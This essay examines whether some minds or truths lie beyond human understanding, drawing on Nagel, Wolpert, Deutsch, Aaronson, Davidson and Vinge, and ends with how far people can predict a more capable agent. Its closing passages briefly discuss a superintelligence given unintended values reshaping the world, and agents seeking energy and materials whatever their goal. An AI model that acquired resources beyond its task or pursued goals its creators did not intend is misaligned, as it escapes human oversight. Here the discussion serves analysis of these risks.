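In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues against the view that reality contains only what people could conceive of. His argument doesn't depend on a theory of how people form concepts. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the view he opposes as the claim that, for anything that exists, there could be someone who is one of us and conceives that it exists. Someone is one of us only if their mental capacities are neither much greater nor much less than Nagel's own.

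Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can't understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. If everyone on Earth were like this, a philosopher among them might claim that nothing exists beyond what people like him could conceive. He would be wrong, because Maxwell's equations would still hold. Nagel sees no reason to think ordinary adults are in a better position if they make the same claim about themselves. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books draws a similar comparison with dogs. People may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as a dog can't understand calculus.

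This is a good argument that reality could include things human concepts can't capture. It is weaker evidence that it does, partly because nine-year-olds are clever and may fail to understand Maxwell's equations only for lack of time and information, as a reader suggested on AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand*. Someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain for 200 years, with a patient teacher, might eventually understand them.

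Nagel can stipulate that his people never would, but to learn something about real minds, we need to know what would stop them. Paper and time might help if they couldn't keep enough steps in mind at once, but nothing would help if they couldn't form the idea of a field at all. Some adults speak fluently but never learn algebra despite years of good teaching, and it isn't obvious which kind of obstacle they face.

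### The cost of brains

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022), known for the no-free-lunch theorems, builds a longer case from evolution, statistics and the form of mathematics. He begins by asking why high intelligence is so rare. Eyes and immune systems are complicated too, but many species have them, so he doubts that high intelligence is rare simply because brains like ours are hard to design.

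Wolpert thinks the more likely explanation is the amount of energy brains use. For its weight, a brain uses more energy than almost any other organ, so natural selection should favour the brain that uses the least energy while still keeping an animal alive. Human brains should therefore contain little beyond what our ancestors needed to hunt and gather in Africa. If a complete account of reality requires a mental ability that never helped anyone survive and wasn't a by-product of one that did, people probably lack it. Wolpert mentions that people can hold only about seven items in working memory as a sign of how limited our evolved abilities are.

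The same reasoning seems to imply that people can't do quantum mechanics, which didn't help our ancestors survive. Wolpert considers two explanations: the ability to do science may be a by-product of some other trait, or people may have extended their abilities with language, writing and machines, each making the next easier to invent. He suspects that this process has only enlarged abilities people already had, and may never produce a new kind. He could be right, but if by-products and tools have already taken people from tracking antelope to quantum mechanics, the biological demands of brains tell us little about how much further people can go.

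### Laplace's rule and the other species

Wolpert's next argument is statistical. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every nonhuman one lacks some mental ability that a full understanding of reality requires, because it would be unable to understand parts of human science. He suggests applying the rule of succession, a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed for predicting the next case from a series of past ones. He calls this a crude argument, but thinks it makes such deficiencies overwhelmingly likely in humans too.

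Wolpert doesn't work out the figures, but it is easy to do. Say that an unknown proportion p of all species are deficient, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance that n species out of n are all deficient is pⁿ. Averaged over every value of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance that n + 1 out of n + 1 are deficient averages 1/(n + 2) in the same way. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next species is deficient, given that the first n were:

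(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

| Deficient species observed | Probability that the next is deficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2, or 50% |
| 1 | 2/3, or 67% |
| 10 | 11/12, or 92% |
| 1,000 | 1,001/1,002, or 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999999% |

With a billion species, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about one in a billion that humans have no deficiency. But none of those species does science, so the same rule gives a 99.9999999 per cent chance that humans don't do science, even though they do.

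The rule works only if we know nothing relevant that sets the next case apart from the others, and here we do. Wolpert counts the other species as deficient because they can't understand human science, which is where humans differ from them. He himself argues that any species with science like ours would presumably have transformed the planet, and that only humans have done so, although he allows that some whale or dolphin might know a great deal but lack the hands to use it. If we compare humans only with other species that do science, n is 0 and the rule gives 50 per cent, which is its starting value before any data.

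Wolpert could reply by comparing humans only with past record-holders, meaning species that were each the most intelligent that had yet lived. Each could do something new but was still deficient. If there were 12 of them before humans, the rule gives a probability of 13/14, or about 93 per cent. This seems a fairer class than one full of bacteria and beetles, but nobody knows how many record-holders there were, and none of them did science either. The probability ranges from a half to near-certainty depending on which species we count, so the formula adds very little to the observation that every other species has had limits.

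### Mathematics as strings of symbols

Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of human mathematics. Every statement in it is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form, and he thinks it evolved largely for talking around the campfire. It would be remarkably lucky if such a tool could also express everything about reality. We might not notice if it couldn't, just as an ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might think scent trails were enough.

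Finite strings are sharply limited in what they can express. All of them fit in a single list, ordered by length, so there are only as many as there are whole numbers. The real numbers, which include every possible decimal, are too numerous for any such list, so most of them have no finite description of their own. Wolpert asks what mathematics would be like if a proof could contain infinitely many steps, or a continuous range of them with no next step.

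Mathematicians study infinite structures, and they can prove theorems about all the real numbers at once without naming each one. Wolpert answers that these proofs are finite strings that refer to infinite structures without letting people grasp them directly. But he can't say what people would gain by grasping them directly, since on his account nobody can imagine it. This makes his claim very hard to refute and also hard to support.

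Wolpert separates this from limits that people can already describe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent system of mathematics strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, but people understand what such a system leaves out. Wolpert is interested in ideas whose absence nobody would notice. A single-celled paramecium can't answer questions about physics, or even conceive of a question. In a passage from the Aeon magazine version of the essay, excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, he suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its food can was once rock, and wonders whether the dog could ever know that such ideas exist.

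Wolpert accepts that his own essay, which also consists of finite strings, may by its own argument be missing something, perhaps even something that would undermine the argument. He points out that mathematicians reasonably trust their theorems even though they can't prove that their systems are free of contradictions without relying on stronger systems.

### From unreachable facts to unreachable minds

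These arguments are about facts, concepts and theories that people can't reach. A mind would be beyond human understanding only if it used one of those concepts in its reasoning. If an electrical engineer lived among Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds, only part of her mind would be beyond them. They would understand why she eats lunch and puts on a coat, but not why she makes an aerial a particular length.

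Being more intelligent doesn't guarantee having the missing concept. McGinn says that our descendants still won't be able to solve the mind–body problem, however large their frontal lobes become, if they form their concepts from perception and introspection. He also thinks that two kinds of creature could each find some problems easy that the other could never solve. A machine could therefore score far above people on every test and still lack every concept they lack, while a machine that scored below them might have some of those concepts.

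The argument from strings of symbols gives even less support to the idea that some minds are beyond human understanding. Today's digital computers also work with finite strings of symbols, so if such strings leave out part of reality, a program running on one of these computers can't express that part either, however capable it is. Wolpert's argument from the energy brains use does give a reason why another mind might lack our limits. Human brains had to evolve to run on little energy, while an engineer with access to a power station is much freer to build something larger.

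### Faster minds and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

A speed superintelligence that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person does about 27 years' worth of human thinking in a day. A person could follow every step, but would need 27 years to go through them all. If 1,000 people divided up the record, they could finish in ten days, though each would then know only a small part of it. This could be a serious problem for anyone who has to check the system's work quickly, but it isn't a cognitive horizon, because more time and more readers would solve it.

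Thinking faster can't make up for a missing concept. A chimpanzee that thought 10,000 times faster would presumably still never discover prime numbers. Bostrom uses a similar comparison to describe quality superintelligence, which would be at least as superior to human intelligence as ours is to that of chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. If there is a limit to the minds people can understand, minds of this kind would be beyond it.

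### What the chimpanzee analogy assumes

A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet no chimpanzee could be taught what a mortgage is. If such a modest change made so much difference, another one might produce a mind whose plans people couldn't understand even if they were explained.

The difference between people and more capable minds might not be like the difference between chimpanzees and people, as the analogy assumes. Heating water from 99 to 100 degrees makes it boil, but the next degree only makes the steam hotter. People may differ from chimpanzees mainly because they crossed a threshold, perhaps by acquiring a language in which they can state and teach any number of new ideas. In that case, more capable minds might think faster and remember more without having any thoughts that people couldn't eventually follow. We would expect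 a small change to have a huge effect at a threshold, so comparing brain sizes doesn't show whether there is another threshold ahead.

Wolpert's account of evolution gives some reason to expect minds that humans can't understand. Single cells combined into animals, and some animals combined into societies. Each time, the new whole could process information in ways that its parts couldn't, and he expects this to continue. But a person already belongs to a society that knows far more than she does, and she can learn a good deal of it if someone teaches her. So she could be part of a more capable whole and still understand some of it, which a cell can't do.

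Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better analogy than chimpanzees because they can talk, ask questions and take lessons. If they could never understand Maxwell's equations, even with unlimited time and help, then language isn't enough to understand everything ordinary adults can. There would be at least one more threshold between the nine-year-olds and those adults, and there could easily be another above us. If time and help would be enough, the case that some minds are beyond human understanding loses its best example of a mind that has language but can never understand what more capable minds do.

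### Looking for the limit

Human understanding probably has some limits. Fodor's argument and the record of other species both support this, and it would be odd if one recently evolved primate had a mind suited to everything. It is much harder to say where the limits are. In the 17th century, John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond human minds, because people's ideas of matter depend so heavily on their senses. McGinn admires Locke's reasoning but concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. McGinn's own claim that consciousness is beyond human understanding rests on similar reasoning about where concepts come from, so it could also turn out to be wrong.

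Showing that a particular mind is beyond human understanding would take evidence about that mind. Wolpert proposes asking other minds whether there are things that can be known but that we can't even conceive of. People might learn to communicate with whales, hear from aliens, or create cleverer successors by editing genes or building AI. He expects the successors within 50 to 100 years.

People would have to take a simple yes on trust, but they could look for signs that it was true. The nine-year-olds could see that the engineer's aerials always worked better than theirs, and that none of them ever learned to design one, however long she taught them. Wolpert suggests that some of what people now call random, or put down to arbitrary constants of nature, might make sense to a more capable mind. Suppose a machine could reliably forecast when individual radioactive atoms would decay, which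 quantum mechanics treats as a matter of chance, and after decades of lessons the best physicists were no closer to understanding how. People could then reasonably conclude that the machine had a concept they can't acquire. A few weeks of failed lessons would be much weaker evidence, because the machine might just be a bad teacher.

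## The case that human understanding has no fixed limit

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, thinks that people have already crossed the last threshold in the ability to understand, and that no mind could understand anything they couldn't. He made the case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and applied it to AI in his 2019 essay "Beyond Reward and Punishment".

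His argument starts with the fact that a computer can be universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. Turing described such a machine in 1936. An adding machine is not universal, because it can only add, however fast it runs. Modern computers are universal apart from their limited memory, so an old laptop with enough storage can run anything a supercomputer can, only more slowly. Researchers have invented many other models of computation since 1936, and all of them turned out to be equivalent to Turing's, as Šekrst and Skansi (2021) point out in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* Computers therefore have one threshold, universality, and those past it differ only in speed and memory.

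Deutsch argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He concludes that a human brain can think anything an artificial mind can, given enough speed and memory, which technology can supply. He rejects the worry that people might one day be to machines as insects are to people.

In the book he calls people universal explainers, meaning they can create any explanation that any mind could. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. He thinks a machine would have to work the same way to understand anything, so people would need familiar ideas such as creativity and morality to make sense of it. He doesn't claim people could predict its choices.

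If people are universal explainers, it is odd that they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch answers that early cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that hardly anyone tried to have one. If he is right, a long failure to understand something is little evidence that people can't understand it. But this makes his view hard to test, since he could blame almost any failure on a lack of trying.

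### The reply to Martin Rees

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality could be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies in his book that if human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no tool could supply, he argues, then Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

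Scientific American's review of the book, *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, finds Rees more scientific than Deutsch, because natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. The charge of supernaturalism against Rees seems unfair. He said only that some things might have no explanation people could grasp, and quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't follow it.

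Deutsch has a better point when he asks what ability people could be missing. If a more capable mind runs on a computer, everything it does is a program, and people can run programs, so anyone who thinks people would still be missing one has to explain what it is.

### Running a program without understanding it

One answer is that running a program isn't the same as understanding it. Suppose a beginner at chess works through a printout of a modern chess program with pencil and paper. Each instruction is trivial, such as comparing two numbers and turning to another page if the first is larger. After an enormous number of steps she would arrive at the program's move, but she would understand no better than before why it was good.

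Deutsch's own essay contains a similar example: today's computer programs run on universal computers, yet he says they have no idea what they are doing or why. So universal hardware isn't enough for understanding, and people's ability to explain things must come from the program their brains run. Deutsch's argument requires that program to be capable of every explanation, and Turing's work doesn't show that it is.

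Deutsch could reply that if the beginner ran a complete artificial mind on paper, the process would include that mind's understanding. Perhaps it would, but the understanding would belong to the artificial mind and not to her, much as the man in Searle's Chinese room never learns Chinese. His ideas about guessing and criticism suggest a better reply. She could study the chess program, guess what its parts are for, test her guesses and form her own explanation. People often come to understand machines this way, though nobody has shown that it always works.

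Also, unlike computers, people can't erase their brains and load a new program. They have to build new concepts using the ways of thinking they already have, which is why McGinn thinks there are some concepts they can't form.

### A billion billion steps

Speed and memory may also matter more than Deutsch allows. Suppose working something out takes 10^18 steps. A person doing one step a second without sleep would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer in June 2020, could do it in under two and a half seconds.

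In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that some differences of degree are so large that we should treat them as differences of kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He also asks what it means to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program is certain to find it eventually, but nobody would say we know it. Aaronson argues that this is because nobody has an efficient way to produce it.

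He suggests that much of what we call knowledge, such as knowing Spanish, is the ability to answer a wide range of questions in a reasonable time. By that standard, someone who needs 32 billion years to answer a question doesn't know the answer, so Deutsch can't dismiss speed as a detail.

Aaronson decides when a difference of degree becomes one of kind by looking at how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, n. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if the work grows like a fixed power of n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The table compares a person who takes one step a second with a machine that takes 10^18 steps a second.

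| Size of problem (n) | Person, n² steps | Person, 2ⁿ steps | Machine, 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 minutes | 34 years | A billionth of a second |
| 60 | 1 hour | 37 billion years | 1.2 seconds |
| 120 | 4 hours | 4 × 10^28 years | 42 billion years |

The machine easily solves a problem of size 60 that the person never could. Doubling the size to 120 cancels the machine's entire advantage, so it can't solve the larger problem either.

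This gives Deutsch's side a good reply. When the work grows exponentially, a faster mind soon gets stuck as people do, unless it finds a better method, which people can then run on their own computers. Aaronson adds that, in all our experience, the problems his field calls intractable are at least as hard for people as for computers.

Hardware could be an exception. Quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that no known method solves efficiently on ordinary computers, so a mind running on one might do things that would take a person with a pencil exponentially long to imitate. Deutsch can answer that people can build quantum computers too.

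But that only gets people the same results. In the middle row of the table, a person with a good computer gets the answer in about a second but still can't follow the steps. To understand it, she needs a shorter explanation, and sometimes there is one. Aaronson's example is that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person sees this immediately, but the standard logic-solving programs of 2011 would take an exponential number of steps, trying one arrangement after another.

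Nobody has shown that every such result has a short explanation. If some don't, a mind with a much larger working memory might take in all at once an argument that a person could only read piece by piece, forgetting the beginning before reaching the end. More computers wouldn't help that person much, because their own working memory would still limit them.

### Having a theory and being able to picture it

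In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) defend a more cautious optimism than Deutsch's. They argue that McGinn, Chomsky and others who believe some mysteries are closed to human understanding confuse several kinds of limit.

People have representational access to something if they can build an accurate theory of it, and imaginative access if they can grasp that theory intuitively. Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Sliding a square in a new direction, at right angles to its sides, produces a cube. The cube has two copies of the square's corners, edges and face, plus a new edge traced by each corner and a new face traced by each edge. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract, and the same rule gives its parts.

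| Shape | Corners | Edges | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cube | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 | 2 × 1 + 4 = 6 |
| Tesseract | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 | 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 |

Anyone who can follow the arithmetic can work out these numbers, though probably nobody can picture a tesseract the way they picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics is a more important case. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues use it to pose a dilemma for McGinn. If he says that people are closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with very successful science, and people might one day have an equally successful theory of consciousness. If he says they aren't, then people's bewilderment about consciousness is weak evidence that they can't understand it, since quantum mechanics bewilders them too.

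The Scientific American review concludes from the same facts that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, and that science will leave people more and more confused. Deutsch disagrees. He thinks the theory makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe, but the reviewer points out that very few other physicists find this explanation compelling.

Imaginative access can also improve. Boudry and colleagues write that beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics, while experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate it. Experts develop this sense partly by comparing quantum mechanics with things they already know, such as ordinary waves. The claims that the Earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics can seem now.

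### Tools, walls and swamps

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish bare brains from scaffolded ones, which have the help of instruments, writing, mathematics, computers and other people. No scientist could model the climate in her head, but scientists routinely do it with computers. Similarly, people can perceive ultraviolet light only with a detector.

Finally, a limit can be hard, like a wall, or soft, like a swamp in which each step takes more effort than the last. Boudry and colleagues think that if human knowledge has a limit, it is more likely to be soft.

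Increasing difficulty can still stop progress in practice, even if no discovery is impossible. Suppose each discovery in a field takes twice as much work as the one before, and the first takes one person a year. The tenth would take 512 person-years, which a large laboratory could manage. The fortieth would take all 8 billion people on Earth nearly 70 years, and the fiftieth would take them about 70,000 years.

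### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on the pessimists because people keep inventing new tools and combining them. To show that consciousness is beyond human understanding, McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of tools, including ones nobody has invented yet, would bring people any closer to explaining it. He would also need to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't match, which is hard to reconcile with his view that humans can't understand consciousness.

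In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They notice that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that people will never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

The example is a good warning against confident pessimism, but it is selective, because such examples can only involve theories that people eventually found. If there are theories people can't find, nobody could cite them.

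Proving that human understanding has a fixed limit isn't impossible. Mathematicians proved that no construction with an unmarked ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. They didn't have to try every construction, because they knew exactly what those tools can do. Nobody has such an exact account of human thought, and McGinn's conjecture about how people form theories falls well short of one.

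Even with an open-ended set of tools, people could go on having new ideas forever and never reach certain ones, just as the even numbers go on forever and never include 3. Aaronson describes an example from computing. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some simple operations, including addition and multiplication, and a few rules for combining them, such as feeding the result of one calculation into another. The combinations are endless, but none of them can compute x^y for every x and y, because the result can be far too long to write down efficiently.

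Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully describe or understand some parts of reality, and say only that it is premature to predict this. That seems right as a reply to McGinn, who confidently stated that human intelligence will never unravel the problem of consciousness. It has much less force against Rees, who said only that limits to human understanding could exist.

### Languages nobody could translate

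The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different doubt about minds with concepts that people could never acquire. The language of such a mind ought to contain sentences that no one could translate into a human language. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues that people could never recognise something as a language if they could translate none of it.

Davidson's reason is that interpreting what people say requires knowing what they believe, which we learn mostly from what they say. We can begin only by assuming that they are right about most things. He gives the example of a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar kind of boat. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently than we do. If we found no agreement at all with a creature, we couldn't work out what any of its sounds meant,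 so we would have no reason to think it was speaking.

Davidson argues that an intermediary couldn't establish for us that there is a language we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells us that he can translate Plutonian. We would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly. Davidson accepts that particular sentences can resist translation, but says we can make sense of this only because we can translate most of the rest.

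Nagel replies that adults who think they can state every truth in their own language could be as wrong as his permanent nine-year-olds. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this reply explains why Davidson's view is hard to believe but doesn't answer Davidson's reasons for it.

That is a fair criticism, but Nagel's example exposes a gap in Davidson's argument. Davidson says in passing that he will ignore cases where translation works in only one direction. In Nagel's example, an adult can express everything the nine-year-olds say, but they can't express everything she says. A more capable mind might stand in the same relation to humans. If it could discuss the weather and chess with them in English, they would have good reason to believe it had a language, even if they couldn't translate the rest of what it said.

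Edward also shows that translation doesn't guarantee understanding. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and can follow simple checkmates, but can never understand how a player could force mate in four moves, even when the players demonstrate it on the board. The child knows every word in the explanation. So even if Davidson is right that people can translate every language, some truths could still be too complicated for them to understand.

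Whether a sentence can be translated also depends on which version of a language we translate into. Hernández Iglesias argues in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that Davidson's principle conflicts with what we know about how people learn languages and how languages change. The English of 1300, for example, had no words for the theory of electrons, and English speakers added them as they learned the physics. People may be unable to translate a sentence today only because they haven't learned the right words yet, and Davidson's argument doesn't establish whether they could always learn them.

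### Whose understanding counts

Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. This seems a reasonable use of "understands", because each part of the work has someone who understands it and can answer questions about it, and others understand how the parts fit together.

Dividing the work doesn't always produce understanding, though. If 8 billion people could divide the 10^18 steps among themselves and work at the same time, they would finish in about four years. Each person would have compared millions of pairs of numbers, and quite possibly nobody would understand any of it.

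Tools raise a similar problem. Aaronson asks why we should allow pencil and paper but not a computer when judging what people can solve. Whether human understanding is limited depends on how much help we allow.

| Whose understanding counts | What they can understand | Is there a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One person without aids | What she can learn and keep in her head | Certainly |
| One person with books and computers | Also what she can follow piece by piece | Yes, because life is short |
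| A community with its tools | Also what its members can divide among themselves | Unknown |
| People and any artificial minds they create | Also whatever those minds understand | None that those minds don't share |

Chomsky and McGinn write mostly about what one human mind can grasp, while Boudry and colleagues write about what communities can. Fourmilab's review of Deutsch's book extends the claim to the last row of the table, since it counts people's more intelligent descendants among the tools that could help them explain everything. This makes the optimist's case too easy, because the same standard would imply that the apes from which people evolved understood quantum theory, since their descendants do.

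Nagel would not count a person with a dramatically improved mind as one of us. Deutsch expects technology to speed up human thought and sees no reason to treat the result as less human. If brain implants let people follow a machine's reasoning, Nagel and Deutsch could agree on what had happened and still disagree about whether human understanding had a limit.

Deutsch and McGinn also disagree about whether a person with an ordinary brain, given every available tool and as much teaching as she wants, could acquire every concept that another mind uses with ease. Deutsch thinks she could, while McGinn thinks she might never acquire some of them. This disagreement doesn't depend on the choice of words.

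## What can be predicted about a more capable agent

Deutsch thinks people could understand any mind, but he doesn't claim they could predict its choices. The best-known doubts about prediction come from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified with a computer. He never wrote the sequel, about the first amplified human, which he considered the important story. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

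Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they invent a character more intelligent than any person. A novelist can spend a week on a reply that the character gives at once, but still has to think of it.

### The event horizon

Vinge applied the writer's problem to the real future in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. These minds would create still more intelligent ones. He called the event the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

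In an essay published by MIRI (2007), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky calls this view the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole that no light can escape. He describes its core claim as the idea that smarter minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after a superhuman mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone at least as intelligent could know what it would do.

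Vinge didn't consistently hold the strong claim. In his 1993 essay, he predicted that posthuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the idea in 1998, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his contribution, *Singularity*, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. In another message headed *Singularity*, Hanson found the new wording hard to object to and disputed Vinge's timing instead.

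Bostrom, who also took part, pointed out that if the strong claim is right and nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, then nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because they can't foresee what their efforts will do. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) granted that people might be like ants to more capable minds, but thought that even ants can predict some of what people do.

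### The argument from copying

Vinge's principle is more precise than the event horizon thesis, and there is a proper argument for it. Suppose a beginner could predict every move that a chess champion would make, in any position and in the time a game allows. She could then play as well as the champion by predicting the champion's move at each turn and playing it. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict all of the champion's moves.

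The argument is sound, but it doesn't prove the strong claim, because the beginner could still predict most of the moves. If she gets nine out of ten right, she will miss about four in a 40-move game, which is enough to lose the game. She can also rule out some moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak player, is confident that Kasparov won't choose a move that allows checkmate on the next turn.

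The argument also has to specify how much time the person has. A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI and mathematics, objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and arrive at its exact move. This is true in principle, given enough time. The article also specifies that the person has no machine to help. With a second copy of the program and a fast computer, the beginner could predict its moves very well, but she could also use the copy to play as well as the original.

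The principle applies to one domain at a time, and only where perfect play is out of reach. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could play it better. The principle also requires that the skill consist entirely of choosing moves. Tennis doesn't meet this condition, because a spectator might know exactly where a champion is about to serve and still be unable to serve there.

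Nor does the principle rule out understanding a move afterwards, once someone has explained it.

Predicting an agent's exact actions is hard even when the agent is less capable. A chess champion, for example, would have to foresee a beginner's blunders, which is a problem of psychology more than chess. So an unpredictable agent isn't necessarily a more capable one. The forum post *more on predicting agents* suggests comparing two agents' intelligence by whether one can model the other. If an agent's actions follow the squares 1, 4, 9, a predictor that can represent only straight lines will expect 7 after 1 and 4, while one that can represent squares will predict 9. But a reader pointed out that by this standard nothing is more intelligent than a random number generator. Another noted that the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors can be to choose at random, so a highly intelligent player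 might be no more predictable than a die.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone facing a much better player is often unsure of their opponent's next move but confident about the result. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrated it with an imaginary chess opponent based on his guesses about Kasparov, and a later version of the example uses Deep Blue.

For every position, the beginner writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A computer called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

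Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her opponent could win by sacrificing its queen. Suppose also that Deep Blue will make the sacrifice if and only if it works. She then gives Deep Blue a 5 per cent chance of making it. RandomBlue will make it 5 per cent of the time whether it works or not.

| Opponent | Chance that it sacrifices the queen | Chance that the sacrifice works, if made |
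|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 5% | 100% |
| RandomBlue | 5% | 5% |

When Deep Blue gives up its queen, she should conclude that it has found something she missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably given it up for nothing. If similar chances came up on each of 40 moves, RandomBlue would make at least one worthless sacrifice in about 86 per cent of games, and Deep Blue would make none.

The two forecasts can differ only because the beginner can't calculate far enough. If she could, she would know whether the sacrifice worked. She would give it a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, and RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue.

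Her forecast for each move can be well calibrated, meaning that the moves she rates at 10 per cent happen about a tenth of the time, even if she has no idea which moves are more likely. For example, if Deep Blue has 37 legal moves and she gives each a probability of 1/37, she is perfectly calibrated.

The Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, shows how much someone can predict about a game without knowing any of the moves. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is:

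1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player with a lead of 400 points, the power of ten in the formula is 0.1, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Points expected in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 760 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |

A larger gap between players makes the result easier to predict, but not the moves. Players 1,000 points apart seldom meet in serious games, so the last row is based more on the formula than on actual results. ADeLe's ability scales similarly predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, but not the wording of its answer.

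Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't tell their styles apart, so he would make the same guess about either player's next move. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win.

### What it takes to predict an outcome

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city, and can plan and drive well enough. He doesn't even need to know where they started.

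He calls this situation remarkable, but a reader replied that it is not strange. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat corrects each departure from its target, whatever caused it. The reply is convincing, and it means that outcomes can be predictable without any intelligence. Intelligence adds the ability to reach a target in more varied and difficult conditions.

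The approach works well for Deep Blue because its programmers knew what it was built to do. Once it played better than they did, they could no longer foresee its moves, but they could examine how it chose between moves and see that it would try to win. Anyone who designs an agent more capable than themselves, including an agent that designs its own successor, has to approve the design on this sort of evidence.

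The forecast depends mainly on knowing the agent's goal. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that people could predict a good deal about the world after the Singularity from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence, since the superintelligence would have the power to shape the world to fit those values. He acknowledged that its creators might make a serious mistake and give it values they hadn't intended. In that case, anyone who relied on the creators' intentions would confidently predict the wrong outcome, and the machine's competence would make the error worse.

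Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its final goal. Suppose explorers found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the pipes had to keep their shape and that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, almost any large project needs energy and materials, so an agent with an unknown goal will probably try to get them. This idea, called instrumental convergence, helps predict what an agent will seek in pursuit of its goal, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do in the end.

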